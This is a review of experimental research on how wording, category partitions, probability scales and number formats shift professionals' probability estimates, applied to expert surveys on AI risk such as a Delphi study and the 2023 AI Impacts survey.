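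The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved a much larger share to "other" than the students who saw the same diagram. But only 13 mechanics saw the full diagram and 16 the shortened one, so the difference may be partly chance.

The instructions called the listed causes "major", which gave a trusting reader some reason to think the unlisted ones were minor. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying how credible the diagram's source seemed. They also tested the explanations that people forget the missing causes and that people are unsure what "other" includes. Experts who rate AI risks could similarly trust a list, assuming that its designers chose the examples because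 those are the cases that matter.

### Physicians and unlisted diagnoses

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested support theory on doctors and medical students. They told 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman who had had pain in the lower right of her abdomen for 12 hours. Half of the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They told both groups that the patient had only one condition, so each doctor's probabilities had to add up to 100%.

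Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities, now divided into three extra diagnoses and a remaining "none of the above", a total of 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. Appendicitis is a textbook cause of pain in that part of the body, so most of the doctors had probably thought of it. They may have given it less weight when it wasn't listed separately.

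Forgetting is even less likely to explain the next result. The researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and each physician estimated the probability of only one outcome. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the probabilities should total 100%, but the averages add up to 164% (95% interval 134% to 194%). All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in published studies.

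These physicians might have overestimated whatever outcome they were asked about. To check, the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the probability that the man would survive his hospital stay, and half estimated the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, close to the 100% that support theory predicts for two complementary outcomes. This result also counts against the idea that the physicians took the question as a hint that the outcome was likely, because a hint should have raised both estimates. The Tel Aviv physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, which gave them less reason to take the question as a hint.

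The list of possibilities may also affect what people decide. Another 148 students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it mentioned four more serious possibilities as well, 32% did. With about 74 students in each group, a difference this size is close to what chance could produce, so this result is weaker evidence than the other three.

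### When a longer list doesn't raise the estimate

The longer versions in the fault-tree and Stanford experiments mentioned more possibilities and gave each one its own space for an answer. A definition of an AI risk that lists examples mentions more possibilities but doesn't ask for a separate answer on each, so it matters which of these two changes affects people's estimates.

Most of the evidence suggests that the effect comes from asking for separate answers. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the branches of the fault tree had only small effects, while splitting one branch into two made people think it more important. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes a clearer test by Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen. People estimated the probability that a business school other than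 Wharton would come first in the next *Business Week* ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford as examples of other schools did not raise the estimate, but asking for a separate probability for each of them raised the total significantly.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in the experiments for *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004) that listing typical members of a category made no difference to its judged probability, while listing unusual ones reduced it. People who read only a category's name seem to think of typical cases anyway, so a list of unusual ones can draw their attention away from the likeliest. This contradicts support theory's original claim that unpacking generally raises a judgement, and is a reason to be careful about predicting the effect of any particular definition.

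### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, offer a different explanation for many of these results. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability, such as 20% each for five categories, and then adjust too little for what they know. The final answers therefore depend on how the designer divided the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence. Forgotten causes, unclear categories and guesses about what the researcher wants can't fully explain Fox and Clemen's results.

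One of Fox and Clemen's samples consisted of members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise the methods in question. Two groups were asked how many members the society would have in five years, and each respondent divided their probability among five ranges. For the first group, four ranges covered 1,000 members or fewer and the fifth covered more than 1,000. For the second group, one range covered 1,000 or fewer and the other four covered more than 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

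A simple formula expresses the idea:

p = λ(1/n) + (1 − λ)p*

Here p is the probability a person states, n is the number of categories, and p* is the probability the person would state without the bias. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how strongly the person is pulled towards equal shares, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the person ignores their own beliefs and divides the points equally). If an event covers several categories, its equal share is the number it covers divided by n.

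Suppose an expert's unbiased judgement of a catastrophe is 5% and λ is 0.3. The expert's answer would depend on the number of levels in the scale, with catastrophe as one of them:

| Levels | Equal share | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.5% |

Both values are invented and do not estimate the bias in any AI survey. The formula reproduces the two medians from the Decision Analysis Society if λ is 0.25 and p* is about 9%. This calculation is rough because it treats each median as the answer of one typical member. AI experts also might not be biased to the same degree.

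A pull towards equal shares may also help explain the Stanford doctors' answers. The short list had three categories, including "none of the above", which the long list split into four, making six in total. Dividing probability equally among the categories would raise the share for those possibilities from 33% to 67% and lower the share for gastroenteritis from 33% to 17%. The doctors' actual averages for gastroenteritis were close to this, at 31% and 16%. But they weren't just dividing equally, because they gave ectopic pregnancy about 19% and 15%, and its equal shares were also 33% and 17%. The experiment can't distinguish between a reminder of forgotten diagnoses and a pull towards equal shares.

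The way a question divides the possibilities can affect people's answers even when the question doesn't list them. Fox and Rottenstreich asked students in 2003 for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, the median was 15%. The first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hotter or it isn't), and the second suggests seven, one for each day.

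Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans recruited online. The original groups had between 20 and 74 people each. Ding and Feldman again found the effect, though weaker, in most of the questions about probability, including one about a job candidate's chances. They found no consistent support for it in one of the probability questions or in a study of real choices. In the original version of that study, 23% of people accepted a risky bet when its wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 11% when it suggested more. The wording therefore seems to affect the probabilities people state, but its effect on their decisions is in doubt.

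Asking for a range of probabilities doesn't solve the problem. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the lower and upper probabilities people gave for each event both depended on the categories. Online surveys may have a further problem, because nobody is there to question an answer. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model an expert's stated probability as a mixture of the expert's real judgement, a bias towards giving each category an equal probability, and carryover from answers to earlier questions. Carryover seems quite possible in the Delphi study, where experts filled in the same five boxes for one risk after another.

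### Examples in the definitions of AI risks

The AI Risk Repository's definitions vary widely in detail. The definition of dangerous capabilities lists eight abilities, while the definition of competitive dynamics gives no example of what an unsafe system might do, so an expert who reads the first gets many more reminders of possible harms.

The experiments give only weak support to the idea that the longer list inflated the estimate for dangerous capabilities. All eight abilities share one set of answer boxes, as the business schools did in the version where naming them made no difference. Some of the examples may also be unusual enough to lower the estimate. Most people don't readily associate "situational awareness", an AI system's knowledge of its own circumstances, with mass deaths.

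If a more detailed definition raises experts' ratings, the rise is not necessarily a mistake. If a toxicologist forgets about self-copying software until the definition mentions it, the higher rating is the better one. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. Their Tel Aviv result shows that attention to a specific possibility can also push estimates too high, but those estimates could be checked against published death rates. For most AI catastrophes, nobody can say whether such a reminder makes an expert's rating more or less accurate.

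Their advice to describe risks in similar detail is easier to apply. The definition of competitive dynamics could mention a company that skips safety tests to release a model before its rival, or an army that deploys an unreliable targeting system. Ratings of the two risks would then be easier to compare, even if both sets of examples had some effect on them.

Dividing the risks into 24 subdomains, each with its own severity question, could have a larger effect. The experts were in a similar position to the Tel Aviv physicians, who each judged a specific outcome without having to fit it into a total. If someone adds up the estimates for a domain with six subdomains, the sum may be too high even if the subdomains don't overlap. Surveys of AI researchers have produced a related inconsistency, in which a narrower question drew a higher estimate than a broader one.

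The question about top concerns has a similar weakness. If the experts had chosen at random, a domain with six subdomains would have received three times as many choices as a domain with two. Comparing whole domains would therefore partly measure how finely the taxonomy divides each one.

### Five levels of harm

Partition dependence applies more directly to the severity scale, where equal shares would put 20 of the 100 points on "catastrophic". A pull toward equal shares would raise estimates below 20% and slightly lower those above it, so it couldn't explain the high mean of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. It could distort low estimates most. With λ at 0.3, again an invented value, an expert who thought a catastrophe was impossible would still give it 6%.

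A worried panel would produce the finding that no risk fell below 5% even with pragmatic mitigations, but so would a less worried panel whose estimates were moderately biased towards equal shares. This bias would also make mitigation look less effective. An expert who believed that mitigation would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 6% would state 20% and about 10%.

Equal shares give a mean severity of 3, so a pull towards them would lower every score above 3, including all of the top five. With λ at 0.3, the highest score of 3.49 would correspond to an unbiased score of 3.7. The same bias could therefore understate the severity of the leading risks while overstating the probability of catastrophe.

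Saeri and colleagues note that experts put substantial probability on both the middle levels and the catastrophic one. They think the experts were unsure about how large the harm would be, more than about whether it would happen. That may be right, but people who start by giving each level an equal share and then adjust too little will also spread their points widely. Saeri and colleagues say that the estimates summarize experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

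Unlike the days of the week, the five levels aren't interchangeable, because they have thresholds in deaths and dollars that an expert can compare with past disasters. Some panelists clearly used the thresholds. The one who ruled out minor harm because a death had already occurred can't have had a fixed pull towards equal shares. So the formula can't describe every expert, though it might still describe an average.

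Thresholds alone don't remove the bias, however. Fox and Clemen's membership ranges were exact numbers, and decision analysts still gave more than twice the probability when the ranges changed. The analysts may have assumed that the ranges reflected their society's actual size, which would be a sensible inference and not a bias. Experts could likewise infer from a severity scale that includes a million deaths that its designers consider that many deaths plausible.

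No division of the scale is obviously correct, either. *How Many Alternatives?* argues that the set of possible outcomes is often disputed or incomplete, which causes trouble for formal methods of calculating probabilities as well as for people. The rejected sixth level, for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, would have reduced the equal share for catastrophe to 16.7% and the stated probability in the invented example from 9.5% to 8.5%. Splitting the catastrophic level in two, perhaps at 100 million deaths, would have raised the equal share to 33.3% and the stated total to 13.5%. Both changes would produce six levels, so the number of levels matters less than how many of them count as catastrophic.

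The five-level format may still be better than a simpler one. If a survey asks only whether AI will cause a catastrophe, an equal split between the two answers gives catastrophe 50%, and "no catastrophe" is a vague alternative. The severity scale describes four lesser outcomes, and support theory suggests that spelling them out should lower the estimate for catastrophe. Replacing the five levels with a single yes-or-no probability could therefore produce higher answers from the same people.

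Knowing more about a subject probably weakens the effect. Fox and Clemen found it was smaller among more knowledgeable people, and the mechanics' results fit that pattern. But leading experts in decision analysis still showed the effect, and AI experts may have less evidence to draw on than a mechanic who has seen thousands of cars. Someone who studies cloned-voice fraud can use police reports and bank losses to help distinguish a severe outcome from a catastrophic one, while someone who studies AI systems that pursue their own goals has laboratory tests and a few incidents, none of which caused close to a million deaths.

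If the pull varies in this way, it could change the ranking of the risks as well as the level of the estimates. Suppose two panels rate different risks and both have an unbiased estimate of 5%. The panel with good data has a λ of 0.1 and states 6.5%, while the panel with little data has a λ of 0.5 and states 12.5%. The second risk would appear almost twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. Repeated rounds wouldn't necessarily correct this, because experts would compare their answers with a group average that contains the same bias.

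## Experiments on wording and number formats with professionals

In the fault-tree and diagnosis experiments, people saw different lists of possibilities. Other researchers have kept the facts the same and changed only the wording, the probability scale or the number format. They tested physicians, forensic psychologists and judges as well as students, so their results help show how far expertise protects people from framing effects.

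### Survival and mortality

McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered a better chance of surviving five years but a higher risk of dying straight away.

Some people read that of every 100 patients who have surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 within a year and 66 within five years. Others read the same figures as survival, with 90 patients living through treatment, 68 alive after a year and 34 after five years. All three groups chose surgery more often with the survival wording. Among the physicians, 84% chose surgery with the survival wording and 50% with the mortality wording, according to *Puzzle*, a short retelling on Statistics.com. The retelling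 calls the physicians surgeons and reduces the question to the first month, so it is not the best source for exact figures.

All three groups also chose surgery more often when the question named the two treatments than when it didn't. Physicians may know things about surgery that the statistics leave out, so this difference isn't necessarily a framing effect. Experts who see the name of an AI risk can similarly draw on outside knowledge, some of which may be about a different risk from the one in the definition.

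Tversky and Kahneman (1986) argue in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that results like these violate invariance, the principle that a rational person's preferences don't depend on how the options are described. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* rejects this principle as a general standard of rationality. The objection has some merit, because a doctor who tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation may be implicitly recommending it, and a sensible patient would take that into account.

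The direction of the effect is hard to predict, so a survey designer can't assume that positive wording will always make people more cautious or always make them less cautious. In the classic framing experiments, people prefer a safe option when they read about lives saved and gamble more readily when they read about lives lost. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) calls the result of the lung cancer question a "reverse pattern" because the survival wording makes people more willing to accept the immediate risk of surgery. In other medical questions, such as ratings of drugs, preferences follow the classic pattern.

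The most likely explanation for the lung cancer result is that the mortality wording makes people think of dying on the operating table. The definitions and scenarios in an AI risk survey can direct attention in the same way. The phrase "mass harm" in two of the Delphi study's definitions may do this, and so may the pragmatic mitigations scenario, which mentions efforts to address risks but not how those efforts might fail.

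The Delphi study's response format makes it harder to frame a question only in terms of survival or only in terms of mortality, because an expert who divides 100 points among five levels has to consider both the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the chance of having one. But seeing both frames doesn't guarantee an answer halfway between those that each would produce alone. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, a study in which participants imagined being doctors or patients, people who saw survival figures, with or without mortality figures, chose surgery more often than people who saw only mortality figures.

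All of these experiments measured choices, which are weaker evidence about probability ratings than they might seem. McNeil and colleagues gave people the probabilities, so a physician could believe that surgery carried a 10% risk of immediate death in both versions and still choose differently because the risk felt worse in one. Choices can also exaggerate a small change in preference. Suppose physicians rate surgery against radiation from −10 to 10 and choose surgery if the score is above zero. If a third of the scores are between zero and one, a wording that lowers every score by one point would change a third of the choices. The Delphi experts had to estimate the probabilities themselves, so better evidence would come from an experiment in which changing the format changed professionals' own estimates.

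### Probability scales with more small numbers

For *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) wrote descriptions of invented psychiatric patients that covered past assaults, anger, delusions, support from friends and four other characteristics. For each patient, people estimated the probability that the patient would harm someone within three years. They then answered yes or no on whether they would call the patient dangerous and whether they would support coercion if the patient refused treatment.

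One group used a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The other group's scale had 13 options, six of them 10% or lower: less than 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. It then rose in steps of 5 points to 40% and ended with "greater than 40%". Slovic and Monahan first tested 191 people, mostly students, who each rated 32 patients. They then tested 137 forensic clinicians, who assess patients for legal purposes and had practised for 12 years on average. Each clinician rated eight of the patients.

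| | Students, 0 to 100% | Students, more small options | Clinicians, 0 to 100% | Clinicians, more small options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of harm | 44% | 12% | 41% | 19% |
| Estimates of 10% or lower | 10.8% | 67.7% | 20.0% | 49.3% |
| Patients called dangerous | 37.0% | 30.5% | 33% | 33% |
| Coercion supported | 48.6% | 40.4% | 35% | 35% |

The clinicians' mean estimate was less than half as high on the scale with more small options. To calculate the mean for that scale, Slovic and Monahan had to assign a value to "greater than 40%" and chose 70%. Even a value of 100% would have raised the mean only to about 22%. In the raw answers, 45% of the clinicians' estimates on the ordinary scale were 50% or higher, while only 9% on the other scale were above 40%.

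The scales hardly affected anything else the clinicians did. Both groups called about a third of the patients dangerous, and their mean estimates put the eight patients in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). As a result, the same number meant different things on the two scales. Clinicians who gave a patient a 20% probability called that patient dangerous 2% of the time on the ordinary scale and 53% of the time on the other.

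Slovic and Monahan conclude that people treated the options as ranks, from 1 to 11 or from 1 to 13, and paid little attention to the numbers. For example, the students' median threshold for calling a patient dangerous was 60% on the ordinary scale and 20% on the scale with more low options, but both answers were a little over halfway along, at the seventh of 11 options and the eighth of 13. Many low options may lead people to think that low probabilities are normal for such patients, so they place a fairly dangerous patient fairly high on whatever scale they have. Partition dependence would predict something similar, because options of 10% or lower made up 18% of the ordinary scale and 46% of the other, close to the shares of the clinicians' estimates in that range.

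Slovic and Monahan describe the effect as almost as large among clinicians as among students, which slightly understates the difference. The gap between the two scales was 32 points for students and 22 for clinicians, though the comparison isn't exact because the clinicians rated fewer patients. Students who used the scale with more small options also called fewer patients dangerous and supported coercion less often, while the clinicians' decisions didn't change. Professional experience seems to have reduced the scale's effect on decisions more than its effect on numerical ratings.

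This result applies directly to AI surveys that ask experts to pick a probability from a list. If the list goes up in tens, an expert who believes in a 1% risk has to answer either 0% or 10%. The Delphi experts divided points instead of picking from a list. But the Delphi study's severity scale also offers a range of answers, and five levels with "substantial" in the middle may suggest that a typical AI risk does substantial harm. This may be one reason the experts' median scores clustered there.

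The clinicians' results also affect how to interpret the Delphi study's most quoted finding, that 18 of 24 risks had a probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. All eight psychiatric patients had a mean estimate above 10% on the ordinary scale, but only five did on the other scale. A count of risks above a fixed threshold depends on the absolute level of the estimates, and the change of scale affected the level of the clinicians' estimates much more than the order of the patients. The order of the risks in the Delphi study is less reliable than the order of the patients, however, because each group of clinicians rated all eight patients, while the Delphi panels differed from risk to risk.

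As one remedy, Slovic and Monahan propose marking the scale with reference points, either events whose frequencies people know or patients whose position on the scale experts have already agreed on. An AI survey could print the frequency of a past disaster beside the matching probability, much as anchoring vignettes provide reference points for levels of harm.

### Percentages and numbers of people

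Slovic and Monahan accepted that invented cases might have put the clinicians at a disadvantage. They also suggested that training in probability, or questions about how many of 100 similar patients would be violent, might produce more consistent numbers. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) tested these ideas with summaries of actual hospital patients. Questionnaires went to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 (28%) completed them. This time the clinicians estimated the likelihood that a patient would harm someone within six months of leaving hospital.

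A scale with more small numbers led to lower estimates even when respondents received instruction in probability or gave their answers as frequencies. This suggests that a page of instructions about probability may not correct a scale that skews answers in an AI survey.

Slovic and colleagues then tested how clinicians respond to someone else's estimate. Of those who read that patients similar to a Mr Jones had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, 21% refused to discharge him. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused, nearly twice the share, although the stated risk was the same.

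The difference seems to come from the images each format produces. A reader of "20 out of 100" can picture the 20 and forget the other 80. In follow-up studies, percentages made people think of one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody, while frequencies made them think of violent patients. One participant imagined "some guy going crazy and killing someone".

Clinicians who answered in frequencies gave lower estimates on average than those who answered in probabilities. But for the same estimated likelihood, clinicians who used frequencies judged the patient to be a higher risk. So if an AI survey asked experts in how many of 100 possible futures a catastrophe happens, they might give lower numbers than if it asked for a percentage, but readers might find those numbers more alarming.

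The effect may not be as strong for AI risks. A clinician has met many patients like Mr Jones and can easily picture 20 out of 100 of them. An AI expert may find it hard to picture 20 out of 100 versions of the next five years, because nobody has seen them. In a Delphi study, the format could matter most when experts read the group's estimates between rounds. It could also matter in press coverage, where a journalist may turn a mean of 21.5% into "one in five".

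Definitions can also make a harm more vivid. Monahan and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating Violence Risk*, reasoned that if frequencies work through images, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. If that is right, a definition that describes hospitals losing power would raise more concern than one that mentions "disruption to critical services", even among experts who take both to mean the same event. The vivid wording would make these experts feel more strongly about an event they already had in mind, rather than remind them of one they had forgotten.

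The clinicians who replied may not represent their profession. The archived data set *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998* (Slovic and Monahan, 2013) lists three surveys with response rates of 28%, 42.6% and 46.6%. Low response rates don't explain a difference between two versions of a question if similar people received each version. But clinicians who care enough to reply may react to wording more or less than their colleagues.

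### When wording matters less

Judges did not react to number formats as the clinicians did. *Communicating violence risk: judicial decision making in involuntary civil commitments* describes a study of 403 American judges, each of whom read one of ten randomly assigned cases. Some cases gave the risk of violence as a category, such as high or low, some as a probability and some as a frequency. None of these three formats led to more restrictive rulings than the others. With about 80 judges per format, the study would probably have detected a gap as large as the clinicians' 20 points but could easily have missed a gap of 10 points.

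One possible reason for the difference is that judges apply a legal standard and usually hear evidence from both sides, so the image of a violent patient may carry less weight with them than with a clinician who has to sign the discharge papers. The judges' rulings did depend on their legal philosophy and on how much they feared releasing someone who turned out to be violent. Messages that predicted violence also led to stricter rulings than messages that described the patient's risk factors or plans for managing the risk. This result isn't purely a framing effect, since a prediction and a management plan give a judge different information.

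Whether wording has any effect can also depend on the type of case. *Human decision-making in medicine* reports that physicians showed a typical framing effect when they chose treatments for patients with haemophilia, but none when the patients were intravenous drug users. Perhaps the physicians had firmer views about drug users, so the wording influenced them less. The physicians' choices were similar to those of students in an earlier study, so medical training doesn't seem to explain the difference. AI experts who have argued for years that the risk of extinction is high, or negligible, may likewise be harder to sway than those who have never had to give a number.

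There is less evidence from everyday practice. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025), a review of research on emergency medicine, found three studies that reported framing effects. In one, the researchers found examples in five of ten interviews. In another, framing influenced decisions but wasn't among the three main biases. These studies suggest that framing affects clinicians at work, where a colleague's handover can shape how the next team sees a patient, but they don't measure the size of the effects.

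The forensic clinicians regularly have to decide whether a patient is dangerous, and that judgement stayed the same when the scale changed. Many AI experts have no such routine decision to rely on when they rate a catastrophe that has never happened, and the survey may be the first time they have had to put a number on it.

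## Surveys that randomly varied the wording of AI questions

The largest wording experiment with AI researchers was part of the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Several questions had more than one version, and respondents were randomly assigned to one of them, a design called a split-ballot experiment. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the versions rather than from differences between the respondents.

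*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the answers mainly as forecasts. The forecasts are now a historical record of what researchers expected in 2023, but the comparisons between versions of the questions are still useful. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results yet. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, wrote in July 2025 that they should be out soon, in reply to the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025).

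### Every task or every occupation

One group of 1,714 respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

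The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116.

This is odd, because a surgeon's job consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job, so the second event should come no later than the first. For any year *t*, a consistent respondent should therefore have

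P(every occupation by *t*) ≥ P(every task by *t*)

The two groups' answers imply the opposite in all three surveys. The gap between the two dates was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

To get these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers, which show the same gap. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half estimated the probability for a given number of years. These are the median answers:

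| What respondents estimated | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap. If both definitions refer to the same event, the gap is a framing effect. But the two sets of questions differed in other ways, so the survey did not isolate the effect of swapping "task" for "occupation".

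Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people who got the question about occupations could allow for a war or an economic collapse. This probably isn't enough to explain the gap. A typical researcher who gave the median answer to both questions would see a 50% chance of automating all tasks within 40 years and a 10% chance of automating all occupations within 50. If disruption were the only difference, this researcher would have to think the chance of avoiding it was at most 20%, since 0.2 × 50% = 10%. Few AI researchers are likely to have been 80% confident that a disaster would be severe enough to halt automation for half a century.

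The earlier questions may matter more. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and most of the common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, science, healthcare and management. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will find it difficult to forget that job in the next question, whereas someone who reads "every task" may think of typical tasks. If this explanation is right, the later date is the more careful answer to the question as written, but not necessarily the more accurate forecast.

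Some respondents may also have interpreted the definitions differently than the designers intended. When Grace and colleagues tested the questions, their impression was that people might associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work. Respondents might also have forecast when companies would actually replace workers, although the definition told them to consider only feasibility. If so, some misread the question even though everyone received a standardized definition with an explicit warning.

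The gap has confused later readers too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites it as an example of a framing effect, but describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a definition from an older survey. Doing most jobs as well as a typical person is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. With the older definition, an earlier date would be a reasonable response to the difference in scope.

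Many readers never hear about the gap. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the forecast for tasks, and one gave both.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The other main experiment compared the two answer formats in the table while keeping the event the same. One group gave probabilities for three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away.

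Respondents asked to name years gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave the same chance within 34 years. Both groups saw the same definition, so the gap is a framing effect in the strict sense, not a result of asking about tasks in one question and occupations in another.

Adamczewski compared answers in the two formats for a single job, retail salesperson. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance given for full automation by 2043 was 50%. Among those who gave years, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by 2043, whereas about half would have if the format made no difference.

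Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022 but don't explain it. Respondents may have taken the dates as a hint. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may conclude that these are a short, a medium and a long time for this kind of technology, and spread their probabilities accordingly. The forensic clinicians who treated a probability scale as a series of ranks did something similar. People who are asked to supply the years themselves don't get this hint.

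Nobody knows which answer format is more accurate, so the published forecasts weight them equally. The 2047 date is therefore already a compromise between two answers 17 years apart. Adamczewski argues for also merging the questions about tasks and occupations, which gives a 50% date of 2073. He points out that anyone who objects to averaging across wordings should also object to averaging across answer formats. The argument is fair, but the answer formats concern the same event, while the two definitions may not, and an average of forecasts for two different events is hard to interpret. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement, and he recommends quoting a range (a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103) instead of a single date.

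Using both formats every time helps show whether a change of format explains a shift in the forecasts. In 2022, the combined forecast for every task was 37 years away. A year later, even the format that produces later dates gave 34 years, so a change of format can't account for the whole shift. The question about tasks used 40 years as its last date, where the other questions used 50, because of a mistake in the first survey. Later surveys kept the mistake so that the results would remain comparable.

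*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey by other researchers, also gave each respondent either fixed dates or fixed probabilities. It asked AI researchers and the public whether AI could have experiences.

### One more example in a definition

A smaller experiment in the 2023 survey comes closest to testing a standardized definition on AI experts. Respondents read a definition of "AI safety research" and then said how much society should prioritize it. The definition covered research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems and gave four examples, including making algorithms easier to interpret and research on long-term existential risks. A randomly chosen group also saw a fifth example, finding and reducing biases in AI models.

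The extra example made no detectable difference. The groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations, and with 1,329 respondents the experiment could have detected a difference of about 0.15. This agrees with the finding that naming rival business schools didn't change people's estimates unless each school had its own answer box.

The result is reassuring for survey designers who worry about the exact list of examples in a definition. But the definition already had four examples, and the fifth described a well-known problem that many researchers probably had in mind. The question also asked for an opinion about priorities, not a probability. An example that changes what a category seems to cover, such as nerve agents in a definition of weapon development, could have a larger effect.

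### Three questions about extinction

The survey also had three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause or the deadline, and no respondent saw more than one.

| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
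| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last version is narrower than the first, which also covers extinction from AI that people fully control, as could happen if somebody used it to build a weapon. Answers to the first version should therefore be at least as high as answers to the last, but they were lower. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the first version and 10% for the last.

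The medians exaggerate the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people answer differently. In the version about control, 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two or three in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. The means differ by only 3.2 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 5.5 points, so the difference is probably real but modest.

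Support theory offers one explanation. Respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to imagine how a catastrophe might happen, while "inability to control" describes one way it could. A specific scenario can seem more likely than the general category that contains it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Some respondents may instead have read the question as conditional and estimated how likely extinction would be if humans had already lost control. Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance of losing control and a 20% chance of extinction if that happens. The researcher would answer 10% to the intended question but 20% to the conditional one. Each answer is correct for its reading of the question, so this would be a scope change. The survey can't distinguish the two explanations.

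The 100-year deadline also narrowed the question, and here the mean fell, as it should, but by less than two points, which could be chance. Researchers may expect any such catastrophe to happen within a century, or they may not have paid much attention to the deadline.

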